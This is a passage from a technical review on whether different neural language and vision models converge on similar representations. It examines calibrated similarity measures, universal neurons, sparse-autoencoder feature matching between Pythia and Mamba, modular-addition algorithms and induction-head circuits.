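You and colleagues compared vision models with language models, and video models with text models, using the same null calibration. Tree overlap generally rose with capability, as neighbour overlap did. They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

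weight = exp(−|ln(*a*/*b*)| / τ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lengths, each divided by a typical large distance in its own model, and τ (unrelated to the calibration threshold) sets the tolerance. As they made the test stricter, alignment weakened and the trend with capability flattened at both scales. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

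The strict settings, where τ is small, heavily penalise even small differences in length. If two lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.0001, even a difference of 0.1 per cent reduces the weight almost to zero. Two seeds of one model might also fail such a test, so without a seed baseline, a flat trend at these settings is weak evidence about convergence.

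Gröger and colleagues' own evidence on distances has a similar problem. They used a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs, and found no agreement beyond chance at the narrowest setting. Koepke and colleagues report that in DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024 is about 0.80. At that distance, the narrowest setting gives a pair a weight of about two billionths. The measure probably had almost nothing to compare, which would also explain why its raw scores were close to 1.

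The claim of global convergence is doubtful too, because tree overlap is mostly another measure of local agreement. Shi and colleagues prove that, if no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the five-word example, both shared links are nearest-neighbour links, and the links that join the animals to the vehicles differ. In 136 vision–language pairs, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. The remaining links overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs, but their overlap had no established trend with size.

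### Ordering the criteria by strength

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues try to explain why these studies of similar models reach different conclusions. They treat each measure as a criterion that a pair of models can meet or fail. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair that meets the first also meets the second. In its exact form, the main sequence runs from strong to weak:

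1. The models agree on all distances.
2. They agree on the order of all distances.
3. For each input, they agree on the order of the other inputs by distance.
4. For each input, they agree on the *k* nearest neighbours.

Agreement on the order of all distances also guarantees the same spanning tree, but agreement on the order of distances from each input separately does not. The criteria therefore can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Huh and colleagues' idealized learners meet the strongest criterion, but their evidence comes from one of the weakest, which a pair of models can easily meet while failing the strongest.

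The vision and language models in the 136 pairs disagree on the order of distances as well as on how they stretch them. A difference in stretching alone would lower CKA but leave every neighbour in place. Shi and colleagues tested for this by fitting increasingly flexible curves from one model's distances to the other's. In the median pair, allowing any rising curve instead of a straight line explained only a further 0.04 to 0.12 per cent of the discrepancy.

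### Whether calibration removed a real trend

The most direct challenge to Gröger and colleagues concerns the order of two steps, taking the highest score over all layers and then calibrating it. Shi and colleagues show that the CKA expected by chance for one pair of layers is

√(*P*ₐ · *P*ᵦ) / (*n* − 1)

where *P* is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. If one layer uses 64 dimensions and the other 100, chance CKA with 1,024 inputs is 80/1,023, or about 0.08. Layers of one model can differ greatly in this respect. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, even if the highest real score came from others. For mKNN the problem hardly arises, since the chance level is the same in every layer.

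In the following invented example, each model has two layers, and each layer is compared with the same vision model. Chance levels are in brackets, and the highest one is the threshold.

| Language model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Highest score, calibrated | Layer 1, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.40 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Larger | 0.44 (0.05) | 0.32 (0.20) | 0.30 | 0.41 |

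Both layers become more similar to the vision model, and layer 1 still does after correction for its own chance level. But the calibrated maximum falls because layer 2's chance level has doubled.

Shi and colleagues measured how similarity changes with model size in four series of language models, again comparing them with vision models. Each value is a rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA, averaged over the vision models.

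| Series | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remains in Pythia, where the raw score rises by 0.024 for each doubling of size and the threshold by only 0.006. In the other series, the highest chance level grows at least as fast as the raw score. Shi and colleagues also forecast the thresholds from each model's own representations. For Pythia, they used these forecasts and the raw scores to predict which of two model pairs would score higher after calibration. This gave a prediction in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 were correct. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend in CKA kept its sign after calibration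 in all four series. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The reversal on LLaMA-1 rests on three model sizes, and three points have a one-in-six chance of falling in perfect order at random. The explanation is also incomplete. In the invented case, calibrating each layer before taking the maximum would preserve the rise. Shi and colleagues predicted that this would also preserve the sign of the trend on LLaMA-1, but the trend still reversed, to −0.88.

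The fixed-layer result depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Like Huh and colleagues, Shi and colleagues capped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. With the cap, the trends in the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, after subtracting the average chance score, were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme activations can determine whether similarity appears to rise or fall with size on both measures.

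The two groups disagree about how much calibration changes the trends in unbiased CKA. This measure has a correction built in, so its average chance level is zero in every layer and calibration should change little. Shi and colleagues found that the trends moved by at most 0.06, whereas Gröger and colleagues found a drop from 0.65 to −0.01. Gröger and colleagues pooled models from several series and ranked them by capability, while Shi and colleagues compared sizes within each series, but it isn't clear that this accounts for so large a difference.

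### Pairs of language models and seeds

The few results on pairs of language models look quite different from those on vision–language pairs. On collections of 1 million and 15 million items, Koepke and colleagues found neighbour overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 between models that process the same kind of data, including one pair from the same series, OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B. They also gave six language models captions of ImageNet images and compared how the models ranked the distances between captions within each class. The rank correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different series.

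These figures are high, but they don't show whether larger models agree more than smaller ones. Captions of the same kind of object share many words, so untrained models might agree on much of the ordering too. A comparison with untrained models would show how much of the 0.94 comes from training.

Of the four groups, only Shi and colleagues compare training seeds. (The random seeds in Gröger and colleagues' paper control the shuffling.) Their test with growing collections included four pairs of Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds. As the collection grows from 256 to 16,384 images, the median trend implies that overlap falls by about 4 per cent between seeds, about 58 per cent between vision models, and about 91 per cent between vision and language models. Two seeds of this model therefore agree nearly as much on fine distinctions as on coarse ones. All four pairs are the same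 size, so we can't tell from them whether differences between seeds shrink as models grow.

Shi and colleagues also trained many seeds of a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It can stretch its internal representation in one step and undo the stretch in the next without changing its output. More data doesn't remove this freedom. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of seeds came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite sample size, and none of 500 did in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more examples. In this toy case, the training procedure determines whether seeds share their geometry. They did not test whether a similar penalty reduces the seed spread in language models.

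For comparison A, a rise in raw CKA with size, or in the best score over all layers, is not by itself evidence of convergence, because chance alone can produce it. Neighbour overlap between language and vision models still rises with capability after calibration in the original setting. But none of the four papers measures whether language models from different architecture families, such as a Transformer and a Mamba model, become more alike as both grow. The vision–language trend can't substitute for that measurement, whether in Huh and colleagues' original scores or after calibration.

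## Matching individual features across models

To identify what two models have in common, researchers can take each feature one model encodes and look for a counterpart in the other. A similarity score for the two whole representation spaces doesn't provide this detail. How well the features match depends heavily on the unit of comparison, and single neurons, the obvious choice, give the least agreement.

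### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. They scored each MLP neuron in one model as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of text.
2. Correlate these activations with those of every neuron in another seed, and keep the highest correlation.
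3. Do the same with random mixtures of the other seed's neurons, again keeping the highest correlation.
4. Subtract the second value from the first, and average the difference over the other four seeds.

The third step corrects for picking the best of many candidates and tests whether neurons match better than arbitrary directions in the same space. If a neuron's best match is 0.85 and its best match among random mixtures is 0.25, its score is the difference, 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its score exceeds 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis.

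By this standard, 4.16 per cent of neurons are universal in GPT-2 small, 1.23 per cent in GPT-2 medium and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M. The lower figure for GPT-2 medium might mean that larger models share a smaller proportion of their neurons, which would be the opposite of convergence. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons (12 layers of 3,072) but their percentages differ by a factor of about three. Within GPT-2, the number of universal neurons also falls much less than the percentage does, from about 1,500 to about 1,200, because the medium model has more neurons in total (98,304).

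The few universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Most fire strongly on a few tokens and are inactive on nearly all others. Many respond to one particular word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters have neurons that fire on the letter and on tokens beginning with it. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as places in Canada. A neuron with a good match in one seed usually has one in all the others, typically at a similar depth.

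*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study, followed universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. It found that they appear early and become steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and that over 80 per cent of them are still universal at the next stage examined. Although these neurons are few, disabling them noticeably worsens the models' predictions.

Models can also have similar kinds of neurons at similar depths, even if hardly any individual neurons match. Gurnee and colleagues looked at which output tokens each neuron makes more or less likely. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens, such as years, become common after the middle of the network. Near the end, neurons that suppress such sets outnumber them. Five Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. The resemblance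 across seeds and sizes is only in the overall statistics of the layers.

### From neurons to learned features

Two seeds can encode the same properties even when only a low percentage of their neurons match. Suppose model A has two neurons that each track one of two unrelated properties, and model B encodes the same properties in two neurons that each respond to an equal mixture of both. Either property can be recovered exactly from model B, but no neuron in B correlates with a neuron in A at more than 0.71. If each neuron mixes 16 unrelated properties equally, the maximum correlation is 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does.

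A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to undo such mixing. It reads a model's activation vector *x* and computes a strength for each of many features:

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

It then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of the features' directions:

*x* ≈ *f*₁(*x*) · *d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*) · *d*₂ + … + constant

Training adjusts all the SAE's weights to make the reconstruction accurate while penalizing the total strength of the features. The penalty leaves most features at zero on any given token, which makes each one more likely to stand for something specific. The set of features, called a dictionary, is usually many times larger than the number of coordinates in *x*. Because an SAE needs only activation vectors, it works equally well on a Transformer and a Mamba model.

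### Pythia-160M against Mamba-130M

Wang and colleagues used SAEs to compare the Pythia and Mamba models, which share a training corpus and a tokenizer. They trained one SAE on each layer's output, using 24,576 features to represent its 768 coordinates. They then ran both models on the same million tokens and recorded, for each Pythia feature, its highest correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba.

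A raw average is hard to interpret on its own, so Wang and colleagues made two further comparisons. They matched the Pythia model with another Pythia model trained from a different seed, and then with itself, using a second set of SAEs trained from a different seed. The second comparison keeps the language model the same, so it measures how much disagreement comes from the SAEs. The table gives the average best match for several versions of the experiment.

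| Version | Mamba | Another Pythia seed | Same Pythia, new SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (SlimPajama text) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Program code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Another type of SAE (TopK) | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |

The often-quoted figures of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81 come from the first version of the paper, but the published version uses SlimPajama for its main result. The order is the same in every row.

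In the main experiment, the average match with Mamba is 0.319 below a perfect 1. Differences between SAEs on the same language model account for 0.194 of this gap, a new model seed adds 0.081, and the change of family adds 0.044. At this size, replacing a Transformer with a Mamba model therefore lowers the average match only a little more than retraining the Transformer from a new seed. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba is within 0.05 of the best match in the Pythia model trained from the other seed.

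The arbitrary choice of which model's features to start from changes the average match by more than the gap between the family and seed comparisons. When Wang and colleagues started from Mamba's features and looked for matches in Pythia, the average was 0.74, compared with 0.68 in the other direction. They attribute the difference to Mamba having more layers full of simple features, which match more easily.

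The match is weaker for RWKV, a recurrent architecture. Pythia's features match those of a 169M RWKV model at 0.61 on average, and RWKV's match Pythia's at only 0.49. Both are well below the figures for two Pythia seeds. Mamba's features may be unusually similar to Pythia's, or the SAEs may work less well on RWKV. Matching two sets of SAEs trained on the same RWKV model would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports that control only for Pythia.

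Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, so the comparison also can't show how much of the match comes from the data. A Mamba model trained on a different corpus might match Pythia much less closely.

### What a high match means

Each Pythia feature has 24 × 24,576, or 589,824, possible partners in Mamba, so its best match will correlate to some extent by chance. Wang and colleagues checked this by matching Pythia's features with randomly generated dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. They estimate that the average best match with such a dictionary has less than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 0.196, so chance doesn't explain an average of 0.681. The number of candidates may still slightly favour Mamba over another Pythia seed, which has only 12 layers and so offers half as many partners.

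A more serious problem is that the features that match best are mostly simple ones. More than a quarter of Pythia's features have a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but features with near-perfect partners typically fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a suffix. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the features from simple to complex, the simpler ones had better matches in both Mamba and the other Pythia seed. Matches also get worse in later layers, where features tend to be more complex.

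A feature that fires on one token is little evidence of what a model has learned. An SAE trained on an untrained model could find features for "the" and the comma, and these would match their counterparts in any other model with the same tokenizer. The relevant baseline would be an SAE trained on an untrained Mamba model. A random dictionary can't replace it, because its features aren't fitted to the activations. Without this baseline, we don't know how much of the 0.681 reflects learning.

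A low correlation between two features is also ambiguous, because they may fire on the same tokens with different strengths. Suppose legal terms and medical terms each make up 1 per cent of the text, and two features fire on both. One fires with strength 3 on legal terms and 1 on medical terms, and the other does the reverse. Their correlation is only 0.59, even though they fire on exactly the same tokens. Wang and colleagues observed that matched pairs of complex features often share a theme but differ in which examples activate them most, so they could not identify any feature that clearly belongs to only one architecture. Features that matched at a correlation below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable and may be noise from training.

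Matched features tend to be at similar relative depths, with a feature in layer *l* of Pythia's 12 layers most often matching one near layer 2*l* of Mamba's 24. In Trott's terms, this is a positional correspondence between the model families, and it is more regular than the position of the previous-token heads across the Pythia seeds.

### The same comparison at 2.8 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B to check that their findings hold in larger models. Their results are also directly relevant to comparisons A, B and C, because they include a family comparison and a seed comparison at two sizes. The last two rows of the table subtract each match from the match between two sets of SAEs on the same model, which removes some of the disagreement caused by the SAEs.

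| | 130–160M | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia, new SAEs | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| Another Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |
| Shortfall for another Pythia | 0.081 | 0.031 |
| Shortfall for Mamba | 0.125 | 0.086 |

The answer to A and B is yes with or without the subtraction. The two families match better at the larger size, and so do the two Pythia models. The answer to C depends on the subtraction. Without it, the large models of different families (0.792) are more alike than the small Pythia seeds (0.725), as the convergence claim predicts. With it, the large families have a shortfall of 0.086 and the small seeds 0.081, so the answer is narrowly no.

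These numbers are among the most relevant to the claim, but they support it only weakly. They cover just two sizes, with one pair of models for each comparison. At 2.8B, the "other" Pythia is an earlier release, and Wang and colleagues don't say that it differs only in its seed. Larger models also have more layers and usually get larger dictionaries, so each feature probably has more possible matches. The SAEs on the larger models may also contain a greater share of simple features, which would raise all three averages.

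As models grow, those that differ only in seed also seem to converge faster than those from different families. The shortfall for Mamba is 1.5 times that for another Pythia in the small models and 2.8 times in the large ones. If this trend is real, the finding that changing the family reduces feature matching little more than changing the seed may apply only to small models.

### Two dictionaries for one model

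SAEs can differ far more than you would expect from Wang and colleagues' averages. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed that set the SAEs' initial weights.

Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Unlike Wang and colleagues' method, this prevents several features in one dictionary from sharing a partner in the other. An SAE has two weight vectors for each feature, one that detects it (*w*ᵢ above) and one that writes it (*d*ᵢ), and they ran the matching separately on each. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7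 each time.

For Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of about 33,000 features were shared, compared with 30 per cent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Simply matching each feature to the most similar one gave nearly the same shares, so the choice of matching algorithm hardly affects these results. Even with nine SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

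These percentages measure the instability of the SAEs. Each comparison used only one language model, so they are not evidence that models trained from different seeds have different features. The same instability can make two models look more different than they are. A researcher who trained one such SAE on each of two identical copies of Llama 3 8B would find that the SAEs share 30 per cent of their features, and might conclude that the models are mostly different.

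A model can have a feature that is missing from an SAE's dictionary. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An automated test rated the feature's description as fairly accurate, but the closest feature in a second SAE was unrelated. Both SAEs received the same activations, so the information was available to both. Features that rarely fire were the most likely to have no match in the other SAE, although some frequent ones had none either. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but only one of many.

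The same dictionaries can have an average match of 0.81 and a shared fraction of 42 per cent. If 42 per cent of features had perfect partners and the rest were matched at 0.67, the average would be 0.81. The two studies also measure different things. Paulo and Belrose compare weight vectors, which is possible only within one model because both SAEs must use the same coordinates. Wang and colleagues compare activations over text, which also works between models.

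How well features match also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. They found that SAEs trained with a penalty on the total strength of the features, like those in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, are more stable. Likewise, in Wang and colleagues' results, the match between two sets of SAEs on the same model drops from 0.806 to 0.726 with TopK.

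It is less clear how instability changes with model size. Paulo and Belrose find less overlap in larger models, but they also find less overlap in larger dictionaries on the same model. Their Llama dictionary was four times as large as their Pythia one, so dictionary size alone may explain the drop from 42 to 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues' SAEs, by contrast, agreed better at 2.8B than at 160M. Instability that increases with size could hide real convergence between large models, while instability that decreases could create the appearance of convergence. A comparison across sizes therefore needs an SAE-seed control at each size.

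### A score of 99.98 per cent

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report far stronger agreement between the families. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, they matched 12,288 SAE features from the middle layer of Mamba-130M with 32,768 from the middle layer of Pythia-70M. They report that 99.98 per cent of the Mamba features are strongly aligned with a Pythia feature, and take this as support for universality.

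They ignored how strongly a feature fires and recorded only whether it fires at all on each of 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They then measured the overlap between two features by the Jaccard index:

*J* = (tokens on which both fire) / (tokens on which at least one fires)

*J* is 1 if two features fire on exactly the same tokens and 0 if they never fire together. Each Mamba feature's score is its highest *J* with any Pythia feature.

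The highest score in the study is 0.41, so even the best-matched pair of features fires together on only 41 per cent of the tokens where either fires. The 99.98 per cent refers to features scoring above 0.35, a cut-off that Nagaraj and colleagues chose after seeing that all scores lay between 0.23 and 0.41. They acknowledge that the cut-off only describes their data and that random pairs of features would provide a better standard, but they did not compute one.

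Chance alone could produce such scores if the features fire often. Two unrelated features that each fire on a fraction *p* of tokens have an expected Jaccard index of *p*/(2 − *p*). This is 0.005 if they fire on 1 per cent of tokens and 0.33 if they fire on half. A Pythia feature that fires on every token would have an index of 0.40 with any Mamba feature that fires on 40 per cent of tokens, whatever the two represent. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often their features fire, so readers can't correct the scores for chance overlap.

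The distribution of scores is also suspicious, because all but three of the 12,288 features score between 0.35 and 0.41. If the dictionaries contained ordinary single-token features like those in Wang and colleagues' study, some pairs should score close to 1. The narrow range and lack of good matches look more like the result of a few very frequent Pythia features being paired with every feature in the other model.

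The study also has no seed comparison, and the Pythia dictionary is almost three times as large as the Mamba one, which gives each Mamba feature more chances of a match. Without a chance level, the 99.98 per cent is not evidence for or against convergence. The difference in size also weakens a second finding, that Mamba combines unrelated formatting details in one feature where Pythia has a dedicated one, because a smaller dictionary may have to combine features regardless of the model. That finding is based on a single pair.

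### Decomposing weights instead of activations

SAEs are part of the problem, so a different way of dividing up a model might give more stable units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) divides up the weights themselves. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Training favors a division in which only a few subcomponents matter for any given input. The model's output must stay the same when the others are removed, even if the combination of removals is chosen adversarially to disrupt it.

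This is a stricter requirement than reconstructing activations, because it ties each unit to what the model computes. In principle it also applies to any architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues report less feature splitting, where one feature breaks up into several narrower ones, than with activation-based methods. Feature splitting is one reason two dictionaries for the same model can differ.

Their results also bear on whether the attention head is the right unit to compare. In the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they decomposed, subcomponents in the attention layers typically span several heads. This includes the subcomponents that attend to the previous token, with different heads carrying different parts of the information. If Pythia models work the same way, Trott's score for the single strongest head measures only part of the mechanism, and two seeds could have the same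 previous-token mechanism but divide it differently among their heads.

Any comparison of weights needs a chance level as well. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate one for the overlap between the directions that two random heads read from, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is approximately

*h* / (*m* + *h* + 1)

where *h* is the number of dimensions in a head and *m* the number in the residual stream. For their model (*h* = 128, *m* = 768) this gives 0.14. In a model with the same heads and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, it would be only 0.03, so an uncorrected overlap could fall with size even if the heads were equally well matched.

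As with SAEs, agreement between two decompositions of one model would show only that the method is stable. Showing that two models share subcomponents would require decomposing several models and comparing the results, with the agreement between decompositions of a single model as the ceiling for agreement across models.

### Number representations as a hard case

Models can share a feature by one sound measure and lack it by another. Fu and colleagues (2026) found that many types of language model share periodic features, which are parts of their representation of a number that repeat at regular intervals as the number increases. But a linear classifier can read off a number's remainder, such as the remainder when it is divided by 5, in only some of these models.

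A feature that repeats every five numbers does not necessarily reveal a number's remainder after division by 5. Suppose a model represents the number *n* only by cos(2π*n*/5). This value is 0.31 for remainders of both 1 and 4, and −0.81 for both 2 and 3, so no classifier can tell 1 from 4 or 2 from 3. If the model also stores sin(2π*n*/5), the five remainders become the corners of a regular pentagon. A straight line can separate any corner from the other four, so a linear classifier can identify every remainder.

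Noise can have a similar effect. The Fourier transform, a standard test for periodicity, measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each interval. Suppose one coordinate is 0.1 higher than average for even numbers and 0.1 lower for odd ones, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the repeating part has ten times the noise's average power at an interval of two, which produces a clear spike. But a classifier using this coordinate to identify even numbers would be right only 54 per cent of the time, because it classifies each number from a single noisy value, while the transform combines all 1,000.

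The difference matters for the convergence claim because later layers also have to work with one number at a time. Two models with the same spikes may differ in whether later layers can easily use the remainder, and a study that compared only the spikes would count them as sharing the feature.

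## Comparing circuits and testing them by intervention

Two models can represent numbers in the same way and still calculate with them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, so that the count returns to 0 after 58. The trained networks usually arranged the numbers in circles, with the number *a* at

(cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/59

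and *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing. A study that only matched features would find circles in all of these networks and count them as alike. But the networks have at least two ways of using the circles to add.

### Two ways to add on a circle

A clock face with 12 numbers shows the difference. Each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

- The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1.
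- The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies in the direction of 15°, and doubles that angle. This also gives 30°.

The Pizza algorithm works because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. For 10 and 3, 2 and 11, and 6 and 7, the line runs from 15° to 195°, and doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock face, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different.

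This weakness makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart. For each candidate answer *c*, the networks compute a score that is approximately

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

On the clock face, the extra factor in the Pizza score is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but 0.26 for 10 + 3. A Pizza network's confidence in a sum therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

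That network had constant attention weights, while a similar one with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm. For each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula explained about 75 per cent, so a wrong account of a mechanism can fit a model's outputs fairly well. Zhong and colleagues also found that networks switched abruptly between the algorithms as width and attention strength varied. A larger network of the same design may therefore add differently from a smaller one.

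Whether these are two mechanisms depends on how abstractly we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at a roughly regular spacing. In one Pizza network, for example, a neuron that is active at *a* is also active at *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. Several groups with different spacings together identify the answer. The networks share an algorithm at this level of description, but predicting which sums are difficult for a network still requires knowing which version it uses.

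### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test what a component does by changing it and observing the effect on the output. In an ablation, they remove the component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. In activation patching, they replace its activation with the one it has on a different input.

A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer is "John". Suppose the model scores "Mary" 3 points higher than "John" on the original sentence and 3 points lower on the altered one. A researcher runs the model on the original sentence but replaces one attention head's output with its output on the altered sentence. If the lead for "Mary" falls from 3 to 1, this head accounts for 2 of the 6 points of difference between the two sentences.

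Path patching tests a connection between components by changing the output of one head, letting the change affect the result only through certain later heads, and holding the other heads at their original values. This can show whether a head matters because of what a particular later head does with its output. Neither correlations between activations nor a match between two sets of features can establish this.

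Ablating an attention head can understate its normal effect, because other heads may compensate for the loss. Setting the head's output to zero can also put the model in a state that never occurs with real text, which may cause errors unrelated to the head's function. Patching reduces this problem because the replacement output comes from a real input, but the result then depends on which input the researcher chose.

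### The induction circuit step by step

The induction circuit is small enough to follow by hand. In ordinary English, "river" is not a likely next word after "plum river gate plum", so a model can predict it only by using its earlier appearance after "plum".

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | (no earlier token) |
| 2 | river | "plum came before" |
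| 3 | gate | "river came before" |
| 4 | plum | "gate came before" |

1. In an early layer, the previous-token head adds the information in the last column to each position's vector.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 4 searches for a position where "plum came before". Only position 2 matches.
3. The head turns the quality of each match into an attention weight. If position 2 scores 5 and the others score 0, its weight is *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 3), or 0.98.
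4. The head copies the token it attends to by raising that token's score. If full attention would add 3 points to "river", the head adds 2.94. A probability of 2 per cent then rises to about 28 per cent.

Now suppose a researcher ablates the previous-token head. No position matches any more, so the induction head gives each of the four positions a weight of 0.25. It adds 0.75 points each to "river" and "gate", and 1.5 points to "plum", which occurs twice. The prediction fails even though the induction head is intact.

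Patching can test the same connection in the other direction. In "moss river gate plum", "plum" has not occurred before, so nothing in the text leads the model to predict "river". The researcher then replaces the previous-token head's output at position 2 with its output at that position in the original sequence. If the model now predicts "river", the induction head must be using the patched output.

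### Induction heads in models of different sizes

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) provided the earliest broad evidence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied 34 Transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. They identified induction heads by the heads' behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens.

These heads formed abruptly in models of every size that had more than one layer, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there.

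One-layer models did not develop induction heads, as expected, since the circuit needs two heads in sequence. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a head could match on a mixture of the current token and the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, the improvement in in-context learning also occurred in one-layer models, and in deeper models it came earlier in training than it had before.

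The evidence that induction heads enable models to learn from context becomes weaker as the models get larger. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this ability. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and sometimes had only 15 checkpoints to establish that induction heads formed at the same time as learning from context improved. They also acknowledge that both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine the results of several layers.

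The final score of 0.4 nats was similar across model sizes, but this doesn't show that large and small models learn from context in the same way. A small model whose loss falls from 3.4 to 3.0 between the two positions gets the same score as a large one whose loss falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Heads are also classed as induction heads by their behaviour alone. Finding them at every size therefore supports weak universality, but doesn't show whether the induction heads of two large models are more alike than those of two small ones.

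Theoretical work suggests one reason why this circuit is so common. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified Transformer trained on a minimal version of the task. They proved that training can change the weights in at most 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that only three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. If training restricts the weights of real models in a similar way, different seeds would have few alternatives to learning this circuit. Circuits for other tasks may vary much more between seeds.

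### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits for four simple tasks, including the one with John and Mary, across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each model and checkpoint, they estimated the importance of every connection between components and looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the activations on all other connections with those from an altered input.

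They examined the John-and-Mary circuit in most detail. It has three stages:

- Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
- S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

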